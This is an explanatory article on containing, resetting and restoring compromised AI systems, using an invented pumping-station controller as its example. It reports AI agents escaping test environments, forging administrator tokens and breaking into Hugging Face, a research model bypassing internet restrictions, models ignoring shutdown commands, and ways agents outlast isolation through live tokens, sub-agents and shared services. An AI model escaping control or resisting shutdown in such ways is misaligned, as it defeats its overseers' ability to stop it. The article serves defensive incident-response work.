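# Isolating, resetting and restoring a compromised AI system

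## What it means to isolate, reset and restore an AI system

Operators who suspect that an AI system no longer acts only as they authorised can isolate it by cutting it off from the networks and machines it acts on, reset it to an earlier state they trust, and later restore it to service. Engineers have long done the same with ordinary computers. The job is harder to finish with an AI system, because much of its behaviour comes from training rather than from code that anyone can read, and because it may have spent months making changes in other machines.

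An *AI controller* is an AI system that acts on equipment or other software without a person approving each action. An *agent* is a language model with access to tools, accounts and files, so it can carry out multi-step tasks. The software that gives the model this access is its *harness*.

In this invented example, a water company owns a pumping station ninety minutes by road from the nearest technician. The station lifts river water into a storage tank, which feeds a small town by gravity. For 14 months, an AI controller has run the pumps and valves. It reads the tank level, the flow and the motor temperatures, forecasts the town's demand, and pumps when electricity is cheap. Its supplier retrains the model every month on the station's records. The controller also keeps written notes on past faults and looks them up when similar readings recur. These notes help it handle a sticking valve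 that no manual mentions. At 2.40 one night, the controller does several things that the engineer on call cannot explain. It starts both pumps with the tank almost full, closes and reopens the outlet valve, and raises the high-water threshold in the station's separate alarm unit.

### Compromise and its three sources

A *compromise* here means a state in which the system no longer acts only as its operators authorised. This is broader than the usual meaning in computer security, which implies an intruder. At the pumping station, a compromise could have three causes. An attacker may have a stolen maintenance password, or may have used prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model will read and treat as an instruction. The data may be bad. For example, the level sensor may have read low since spring, with each monthly retraining building more of the error into the model.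 Or, without any interference or bad data, training may have produced a behaviour that appears only at a combination of tank level and electricity price that had never occurred before.

These sources partly overlap. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, sorts AI failures into intentional ones, such as backdoors and data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions and data drift. Bad data therefore appears in both categories.

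*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, calls an AI system's own unauthorised behaviour an "SI control incident". It defines this as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether on the task or to ensure human oversight. SI stands for super intelligence, the term an executive order directs federal agencies to use instead of artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system or its information. An event can be both. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations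 Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recounts one such case, in which OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

In that definition, "uninstructed" excludes misbehaviour caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model. The agencies count such actions as instructed, and so do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot for the organisations on the receiving end. The distinction seems reasonable for a laboratory classifying an incident afterwards, but it is not much use to the engineer at 2.40, who would see the same commands on her screen under all three explanations. Stopping the controller is a sensible response to any of them, but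 the fixes differ. A stolen password calls for a new password, a bad sensor for a new sensor and an older model, and a bad habit from training perhaps for a different model altogether.

### Shutdown, isolation, sandboxing and factory reset

People use these terms loosely, but the differences matter most when someone has to act quickly. *Shutdown* ends the system's computation. *Isolation* cuts the system off from networks, tools and credentials while keeping its internal state. It is called *self-isolation* when the system itself, or a component built into it, starts the process. A *sandbox* is a confined environment in which the system can run without reaching anything outside. A *factory reset* returns the system to the state its maker shipped, or to another verified image, and discards all later changes.

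| Measure | What it stops | What it keeps | Can operators undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | All of the system's computation | Whatever is on disk; the contents of working memory vanish | Yes, by restarting, though a stored compromise restarts too |
| Isolation | New effects on anything outside | Everything, working memory included | Yes, by reconnecting |
| Sandboxing | Effects outside the confined environment | Everything, and the system can go on running and changing | Yes, by moving the system back out |
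| Factory reset | Behaviour that depended on discarded changes | Only the verified image | No, unless someone copied the old state first |

Isolating the controller does not cancel commands it has already sent, so a pump ordered to run will keep running until something else stops it. The station therefore needs a *safe state*, a condition in which the equipment can stay without causing harm, or a *fallback controller*, a simple and verified controller that takes over. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop pointed out that an agent can reach many tools and connected services, so isolating a single host may leave unauthorised activity running elsewhere. They wanted responders to contain an agent by what it has permission to do, as well as by the machine it runs on. A kill switch, a control that forces a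 shutdown, may likewise fail to stop jobs the agent has started on somebody else's servers.

Sandboxing is mainly a way to investigate a suspect system. The water company could feed the suspect controller that night's sensor readings and see whether it sends the same commands again. Seeing the same commands would be informative, but the company would learn little if they didn't recur, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. The workshop participants listed this among the obstacles to forensic work.

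"Factory" can also mislead, because the controller the supplier shipped 14 months ago had had no exposure to this station. The company would like a *known-good state*, a stored version that it has reason to believe predates or excludes the compromise. The candidates are its monthly *checkpoints*, saved copies of the system's state from which it can restart. *Restoration* is the later step of putting the system back into service with whatever state the company judges sound.

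### The layers in which an AI system holds state

Whether a reset works depends on what it covers. An AI system of the pumping station's kind holds state in at least seven places:

- Firmware, the code built into hardware that starts it up. The station has some in its industrial computer, in the network card and in the pump drives.
- Operating software, which includes the operating system, the control program and the harness around the model.
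- Weights, the numbers a model learned in training, which determine how it behaves.
- Prompts and settings, such as standing instructions and the maximum pump speed.
- Memory and retrieval stores, meaning the controller's notes on past faults and any documents it looks up.
- Credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let it log in elsewhere.
- Changes it has made in other systems. The new threshold in the alarm unit is one, and a work order or a new user account would be another.

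Replacing the computer's disk with a clean copy deals with the second layer and perhaps the next three. It may well leave the firmware unchanged, and it cannot change the alarm unit. Credentials are harder to deal with, because deleting the controller's copy of a password does not cancel the password, and the server at the other end will still accept it from anyone who has it. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue these identities before an incident, including service accounts, chains of trust between services and the tokens that let one program act for another.

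He also tells them to map their training pipelines, retrieval sources and feedback loops. The pumping station has such a loop, because the supplier will train next month's model on records of what the controller does tonight. A fault in one layer can therefore spread to another by itself. *Persistence* means that a compromise survives a restart, repair or reset. For example, a misleading note in the memory store would survive a complete replacement of the weights and then affect the new model. Checking any layer also requires something beneath it that is already sound. Engineers assume that one small part of the machine is sound and use it to check everything else. They call this part the *root of trust*.

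### Containment, eradication and recovery

NIST has published advice on handling computer incidents since 1991. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) traces its development from that first document to Special Publication 800-61, published in 2004 and revised in 2012 and 2025. The 2012 revision sets out four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The 2025 revision builds incident response into an organisation's wider security strategy, but containment, eradication and recovery remain the core of the response.

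Containment stops the harm from spreading, usually by isolating the system. Eradication removes the cause and whatever it left behind, for example by resetting the system, changing passwords or repairing sensors. Recovery is the work of restoring the system, including the checks beforehand. The order matters because an intruder who still has the maintenance password could compromise a clean controller once the water company reconnects it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes the same point about far larger emergencies: "rolling back containment without neutralization resets conditions to pre-containment". On Gruetzemacher's account, the system may survive while contained, provided that responders remove the threat before they relax containment.

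Gruetzemacher also recommends different kinds of containment for different incidents. For accidental loss of control, where the trouble comes from how systems interact, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic measures set up beforehand that allow a quick reset. For an AI system that works against its operators, he recommends deliberate escalation, because such a system adapts to each measure. He is writing about catastrophes, and his most extreme measures include shutting down power grids, so not all of this applies to one tank in the hills. The distinction between the two kinds of incident still applies there, and so does its weakness, which is that responders may have to choose a response before they know which kind they face. His framework does not cover detection or verification.

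People disagree, even at NIST, about how well the old sequence fits AI. According to the abstract of Saul's talk, which NIST (2026) published with the workshop programme, each of the four phases needs rethinking when a model or an autonomous agent is under attack. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. According to the report, as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, conventional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. Participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can react. NIST now plans to revise SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so the engineer with the unexplained commands would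 need to consult both.

Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders may suspend an entire system unnecessarily when they cannot see why the AI acted as it did or how far the problem has spread. To avoid this, Saul proposes drawing up a decision tree in advance that records what the organisation can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

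### The guide of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA published their guide on 16 October 2026, after several AI companies reported that summer that their models had escaped test environments. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say it may also apply to those who deploy them. Their examples of a control incident include unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, so the guide may be relevant to the pumping station.

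Much of the preparation stage is ordinary security practice, except that operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should give each agent only the access its task requires, discard infrastructure after one use where they can, and route any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also map the ways an agent could persist, especially channels for copying model weights or running a model unmonitored. The agencies also want operators to have mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent, to set out in writing which response follows which event, and to run drills.

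National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the response in detail. Operators automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. They preserve weights, checkpoints and logs as needed for the investigation, revoke the credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and close off hidden ways back in. The numbered practices list preserving evidence before shutdown, but the numbers are not a timetable. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the shutdown policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

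Under the single practice for recovery, operators rebuild the system from verified baselines of the weights, harness code, container images and tool configurations. Before any restart, they confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and they check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect next time, a requirement that has no equivalent for an ordinary server.

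The TechRadar column also criticizes the agencies for recommending monitoring of the model, harness, host and network but omitting identities and access tokens. This is a fair criticism of the monitoring advice, since a deployed agent does most of its work through identities and access tokens. The criticism applies less to the response stage, which explicitly includes revoking credentials. National Law Review overstates the document's novelty by calling it the first government effort on the risks of agents, because NSA (2026) had already joined Australian and other agencies in publishing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 30 April.

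Unlike a laboratory that pauses a training run, which loses time and money, a water company that pauses its controller still has a town to supply. Separate official joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical processes, addresses this problem more closely. According to TechInformed, it covers industrial control systems such as the programmable logic controllers that switch pumps and valves. The guidance recommends fail-safe behaviour and a manual override so that a compromised model "cannot unilaterally make or persist dangerous control decisions", in the words of SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT*.

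### The argument for reset in five premises

The case for cutting off a suspect AI system, resetting it and returning it to service can sound like common sense. It rests on five separate claims:

1. The stop works even though the system is compromised.
2. The equipment can do without its controller in the meantime.
3. The reset reaches every place where the compromise lives.
4. The evidence and learned state that the reset destroys are worth less than what it removes.
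5. The restored system will not suffer the same compromise again.

The fourth is a value judgement. At the station, it means weighing 14 months of learning, including what the model learned about the sticking valve, against the chance of undoing whatever happened at 2.40. The other four are matters of fact, and any of them can be false while the rest are true. The third is false if a password still works after the reset. Even after a perfectly clean restoration, the fifth is false if the sensor that misled the old model also misleads the new one.

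Isolation alone needs the first two premises and hardly any of the others, because it keeps the system's state and operators can reverse it. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer is 90 per cent confident in each of the four factual premises and treats them as independent. Then the first two hold together with probability 0.9², or 81 per cent, and all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. In practice, the premises are not independent. A company that has mapped its controller's credentials is more likely to meet both the first and the third, and an intruder deep enough in the firmware to survive a reset may also be able to block the stop. When premises tend to hold or fail together, their joint probability is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

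A failure of the second premise is worse than a failure of the third, because the tank overflows or the town runs out of water. If the third fails, the company loses some evidence but is otherwise roughly back where it started. The engineer has to weigh either outcome against leaving the controller in charge of the pumps until morning.

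## Self-isolation and who can stop a compromised system

The engineer on call can cut the controller off in several ways, and most of them leave something running.

### Degrees of isolation

The mildest measure is to revoke the controller's credentials. The company marks the controller's passwords and keys as invalid, so it can no longer log in to the supplier's server or the maintenance system. The model keeps running, and so does anything that doesn't need a login. Tokens already issued may also keep working, because many servers accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that the account still exists. A one-hour token issued at 2.39 may work until 3.39, even if the engineer revokes the account at 2.41.

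A system that gets a signing key, the secret that makes tokens valid, can issue its own tokens. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents in a test run found signing-key material on 19 July 2026 that earlier agents had left in a shared software store. The later agents used it to create a new administrator token. Revoking the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this.

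A harsher step is to remove the controller's tools. The harness stops carrying out the model's requests to start a pump or run a program, so the model can only produce text. But this does not stop work the model has already handed off. An agent may have started sub-agents, each of which does part of the task under its own harness, or scheduled a job to run at dawn.

The next step is to cut the network connection, and at the pumping station the effect depends on which connection is cut. The controller reaches its supplier through a mobile-phone link and the pumps through wires in a cabinet. If the company blocks the phone link, the controller still has full control of the pumps. A system may also get around a block through shared services. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach the software store on the company's own network, and in July they exploited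 flaws in it to get out.

Suspending the process freezes it with its working memory intact, which preserves evidence for investigators. Sub-agents on other machines keep running, and the pumps keep following the last command they received. When someone resumes the process, it continues where it left off and can still use any access token that has not expired.

The harshest measure is to kill the process, which shuts the controller down. Even this may not be enough, because many machines run a supervisor program that restarts any service that stops, and other copies of the model may be running elsewhere. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the family of models behind the break-in was shut down. On 29 July they found one more checkpoint from that family, which was handling little traffic, and stopped it too.

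Operators do not have to apply these measures in order from mildest to harshest. If the engineer suspects an intruder, she could suspend the controller first and revoke its credentials while it cannot react. She also has to decide how much to stop. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

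### Fail-stop and Byzantine faults

The quickest arrangement would be for the controller to isolate itself, since it is already on the machine and no engineer has to be called. Whether this works depends on the kind of fault. Computer scientists call a fault *fail-stop* if the faulty component halts and the other components can detect that it has halted. A *Byzantine* fault can take any form. The component may keep running and send false messages about its condition, or send different messages to different recipients. Designers can have several machines vote to outweigh a faulty one, but with unsigned messages it takes at least four machines to tolerate a single Byzantine fault, and the pumping station has only one controller.

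A compromise from any source can produce a Byzantine fault. An intruder could switch off the controller's self-check or make it report that all is well. If the level sensor has read low since spring and the model has learned from its readings, the self-check will compare a wrong reading with a wrong expectation and find that they agree. If one model runs both the pumping and the self-check, a bad habit from training may affect both. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, as Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reported in May 2025.

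Self-isolation is still useful for simpler faults. If the controller detects that two sensors disagree and hands over control of the pumps, the company loses little by allowing it. But the company would be wrong to treat the absence of a handover as evidence that the controller is sound.

### A trigger outside the controller

The usual remedy is a *watchdog timer*, a separate device that counts down to zero. In the ordinary version, the main computer restarts the count every second or so. If the computer crashes, the count runs out and the watchdog reboots it or cuts it off. This handles fail-stop faults, but a compromised computer can keep restarting the count.

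The signal that restarts the count therefore has to come from somewhere else, in a form the controller cannot forge. At the pumping station, this might take two small devices. A relay box would sit between the controller and the pump starters. A separate checker would have its own level sensor and a short list of limits, such as no pumping when the tank is more than 95 per cent full. They would work as follows:

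1. Every minute, the relay box sends the checker a fresh random number.
2. The checker compares the tank level and the controller's latest commands with its limits.
3. If everything is within limits, the checker signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. This is the authenticated all-clear.
4. The relay box verifies the signature and restarts a three-minute count.
5. If the count runs out, the relay box disconnects the controller and hands the pumps to the fallback controller.

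The random number prevents anyone from replaying an earlier all-clear. The relay box isolates the controller unless it receives permission to continue, so blocking the link also isolates the controller. If the box needed an order to stop instead, an intruder could defeat it by blocking that order.

This works only as well as the checker does. A checker that shared the controller's faulty sensor would approve pumping into a full tank. On the night of the incident, the checker would have caught both pumps running with the tank almost full, but it would have missed the new threshold in the alarm unit unless someone had put that on its list. Adding checks makes the checker harder to verify, but the company needs to trust it more than it trusts the controller.

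Expiring credentials apply the same principle to software accounts, since the agent loses access unless something renews them. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar measure in hardware, using chips that run only while they hold a valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against attempts to bypass it. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, also wants the stop mechanism built into hardware. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, from September 2025, he argues that designers of software safeguards assume the underlying hardware is secure and someone can cut the power.

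### From alert to stop at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a trigger of this kind, a central system built for the company's own research that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) sets out the steps. When a researcher starts a job, its code gets a unique number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, a monitor or a member of staff tells Control Room to withdraw the permission. There is a delay because the engines store recent permissions temporarily instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

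OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code changes constantly and exists in many versions, while there are far fewer versions of the engines. The check can stop a job without relying on the job to stop itself. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request until it returns. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule applied at first to research on frontier models and was to extend to other research within days.

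A stopped job loses access to the model, but its other processes may continue, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A script that an agent wrote and launched beforehand could therefore keep running. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no figures on how often it stops jobs or how many stops were false alarms.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the steps before that decision. Automated monitors examine the model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within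 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

If each stage takes its full allowance, just over an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and the stop, and Control Room takes up about 1 per cent of that time. An hour could be quick enough in a case like July's, when the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters. It would be too slow at the pumping station if two pumps can make the tank overflow in 20 minutes.

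The 30-minute rule is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI had no such rule in June, when a monitoring tool alerted it to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills and saw that agents were using the software store to pass messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but staff let the test continue even after the alert they received in June.

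In a similar incident in September, a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and OpenAI described "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room removes the technical part of that failure, and OpenAI said in its incident report that it was also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond soon enough.

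### Finding the agent and deciding who may stop it

Commercial kill switches also depend on detection. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, sells one that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of Mitiga, responds in the article that a brake "doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, knowing it in time, and proving afterwards what the agent did.

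Anthropic's figures support him. It tested the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, with 40 simulated attacks. Half escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only 8 every time, Axios reports. Anthropic designed these attacks specially, so the figures are weak evidence of how often monitors miss ordinary misbehaviour, but they do suggest that a company should not count on an alarm before every serious failure.

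It may also be unclear who has the authority to act. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to stop an agent inside business software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the control structure of a generic AI developer from published safety frameworks and laws. It found a named person who could expand a deployment, but nobody named as having the power to contract it, or to pause, restrict or reroute an AI system. The paper claims only that outsiders cannot tell whether laboratories have such people. OpenAI's incident report lists clearer "decision rights" among its planned changes, including the right to pause activity and to approve restoration.

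The pumping station would need its own written rule, because the expertise is split between the supplier, which knows the model, and the water company, which knows the pumps. Isolation is the reversible step, so it would make sense to let the engineer isolate the controller on her own authority, but to require both the operations manager and the supplier to agree before anyone resets it.

Another common objection is that stopping an AI system may also stop whatever depends on it. The experts IT Brew consulted do not think a universal off switch is feasible and recommend controlling agents locally. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares using such a switch to shutting down the internet globally. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert would have a company list its agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity, so the company can revoke one agent's access and leave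 the others working. Sherlock would also send agents' requests through a gateway that looks for sudden spikes in activity or repeated refusals of permission.

Drills would show whether these measures work. Homeland Security News Wire proposes that organisations withhold access from agents until they have passed a "stand-down drill", a test that an agent told to stop can no longer reach any system and has ceased all activity. It also proposes testing agents as a team, since about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately in July took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A drill with a cooperative agent proves rather little, since the agent may stop only because it was told to. The water company could temporarily replace its controller with a simple program that ignores the order to stop, and see whether the relay box disconnects it anyway. The company should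 also check whether the old tokens still work and whether any jobs are still waiting in the scheduler.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

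Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It would apply to an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to ten times as much.

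The bill probably would not have covered the July attack that prompted it. An incident counts only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill applies to systems that companies offer to third parties. The attack began inside a test, mostly with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also would not help the water company unless its supplier was one of the largest AI companies.

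On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January; otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it. Other proposals overlap with it. The Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the planned Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST to develop ways to find and control agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Congress still had no clear consensus on which of these ideas would make it into final legislation.

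### Continuing, isolating or resetting

The engineer still has to decide whether to use these mechanisms. Suppose she puts the probability that the controller is compromised at *p*. The company estimates that a compromised controller left running during the investigation will do $300,000 of harm. It puts the cost of a reset at $60,000, including the technician's visit and the learning the company loses, and the cost of isolation at $15,000, mostly from running the station less efficiently until someone has established what happened.

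If she lets the controller run while she investigates, the company pays for the harm and then a reset only if there is a compromise, so the expected cost is 360*p*. If she isolates it first, the company pays 15 regardless, plus 60 if the investigation confirms a compromise, so the expected cost is 15 + 60*p*. An immediate reset costs 60 whether or not the controller is compromised.

Isolation has a lower expected loss than continuing when 15 + 60*p* is less than 360*p*, which is true when *p* is above 0.05. It also has a lower expected loss than an immediate reset until *p* reaches 0.75, where 15 + 60*p* equals 60. The engineer can therefore be quite unsure and still have good reason to isolate.

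That assumes isolation prevents all of the harm. If live tokens or jobs on other machines mean it prevents only 80 per cent, 60 of the 300 remains. The cost of isolating then rises to 15 + 120*p*, and isolation is the cheapest option only when *p* is between 0.0625 and 0.375.

| Probability of compromise | Continue | Isolate, all harm stopped | Isolate, 80% of harm stopped | Reset at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
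| 0.02 | 7.2 | 16.2 | 17.4 | 60 |
| 0.10 | 36 | 21 | 27 | 60 |
| 0.30 | 108 | 33 | 51 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 180 | 45 | 75 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 288 | 63 | 111 | 60 |

The upper limit falls from 0.75 to 0.375 because the calculation assumes that a reset stops the harm that isolation lets through. This may hold if the controller has an unknown second phone link, since wiping the machine would remove whatever was using it, but not if the harm comes from a stolen token or a sub-agent on another server, which resetting the controller would not affect. Then the immediate reset also leaves 60 of harm, its total loss becomes 60 + 60*p*, and the upper limit returns to 0.75. Leaky isolation is therefore a reason to reset quickly only when the leak is in the machine itself.

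The figures also rest on the assumptions that the investigation always reaches the right answer, the reset always works, and the pumps are not damaged while the controller is isolated. Another assumption is that the company cares only about expected cost, although a town might reasonably pay extra to avoid the worst outcome.

Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler derive a similar rule for computer networks in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024). They study a service that runs on several machines, or nodes. Each node has a controller that uses security alerts to update its estimate of the probability that the node is compromised. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy is to recover the node once this probability passes a threshold. Their nodes have copies that keep the service running during a recovery, but the pumping station has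 none. Their model also allows for evidence that accumulates over time, whereas the calculation above ignores what the engineer might learn by watching for another ten minutes.

### False alarms and provoked isolation

An alarm is weaker evidence than it seems when compromises are rare. If the controller is compromised on one night in 1,000, and the alarm sounds on 90 per cent of those nights and 1 per cent of the others, the probability that an alarm indicates a real compromise is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8 per cent. Isolation is still the cheapest response to each alarm, because 8 per cent is above both lower limits, but a company that reset the controller every time would usually be destroying a sound system. With about four alarms a year, isolating the controller each time would cost about 60 a year.

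False alarms are easier to tolerate when work can resume quickly. For models that work through long sessions on a user's behalf, OpenAI has a monitor that can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the monitor was wrong. This suits a user at a desk better than an engineer ninety minutes away, and it depends on the user checking alerts rather than clicking "continue" out of habit.

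An attacker who cannot get into the controller might settle for getting the company to switch it off. At the station, this could be as easy as jamming the link that carries the all-clear, because the design that keeps an intruder from blocking a stop also lets anyone who can block the link cause one. Control Room has the same weakness, because taking it down would halt the research that depends on it. OpenAI would lose research time, which is probably a good trade for a laboratory, but a town still needs water while the controller is off.

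One provoked alarm a week would cost the water company 780 a year in unnecessary isolation. Adding these 52 alarms to the usual four would also reduce the probability that any given alarm reflects a compromise to about 0.6 per cent. By the earlier calculation, the engineer should then ignore an alarm, which is what an attacker planning a real intrusion would want.

The company can make provocation harder by adding a second link and recording why any all-clear fails to arrive. A checker's report of a breach of its limits is better evidence than a silent link. The company can also reduce the cost of isolation with a good fallback controller. If that cut the cost from 15 to 1.5, the lower limit would fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and isolating on every alarm would be worthwhile even with the weekly provocations. If isolation cost 50 or more, perhaps because the pumps could not run safely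 without the AI controller, it would not be the cheapest choice at any value of *p*.

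## Keeping the controlled equipment safe while the controller is down

Isolating a station's AI controller does little harm only if the station can manage without it. A conveyor belt can stop and stay stopped, and its owner loses only production. But if an aircraft's flight controller goes down in flight, something else has to fly the aircraft until it lands.

### Safe states and how long they last

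Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if the equipment moves to a safe state when its controller fails. For example, a gas valve is fail-safe if a spring shuts it when the power goes off. A *fail-operational* design keeps doing the job after a failure, though perhaps less well. This usually costs more, because engineers have to build and verify a second controller that can do the job, such as flying an aircraft.

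The pumping station falls between the two. With both pumps off, the tank cannot overflow, but the town keeps drawing water from it. Suppose the water level is 3.5 metres and falls by 0.02 metres a minute, and the tank needs at least 1 metre of water to maintain pressure in the pipes. The station can then go without pumps for (3.5 − 1) ÷ 0.02 = 125 minutes, and the technician needs 90 minutes to get there. "Pumps off" is therefore a safe state for about two hours, after which the town needs a fallback controller that can run the pumps. The safe state must also keep the outlet valve open so that the town can draw water from the tank.

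With some equipment, switching to a safe state can come too late to help. An artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically for people with type 1 diabetes, cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the device's most extreme safety measure is to switch off the insulin pump. The designer therefore has to know which conditions the equipment can still recover from, as well as which safe state it should end up in.

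### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed, pairs an untrusted controller that performs well with a verified fallback controller. A third component, the decision module, chooses between them. At each time step:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts what state the equipment would be in one step later.
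3. If the fallback controller could still keep the equipment safe from that state, the module passes the command on.
4. If it could not, the module rejects the command and puts the fallback controller in charge.

The fallback controller's *recoverable region* is the set of states from which it can keep the equipment safe indefinitely. Phan's team illustrates this with a small simulated rover whose fallback controller starts by braking. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the rover's stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*). Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its maximum deceleration is 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 0.2 metres to stop. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the designers allow another 0.01 metres for anything that sticks out between two sensors. At top speed, the rover is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least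 0.41 metres away. The decision module simulates the next tenth of a second and switches to the fallback controller if the proposed acceleration would take the rover out of the recoverable region.

The decision module evaluates a command only by the state it would put the equipment in, so it does not have to determine whether or how the AI controller is compromised.

This works only while the fallback controller and the decision module are sound. In *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022) describe a version that puts both on a dedicated processor, and another that also monitors the main controller for indirect signs of an attack. They still rate all Simplex designs as unsuitable against attackers, because an intruder may find a weakness that all the controllers share. That objection seems fair when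 both controllers are programs on one computer, but it is weaker when the fallback controller runs on separate hardware with its own level sensor and no network connection.

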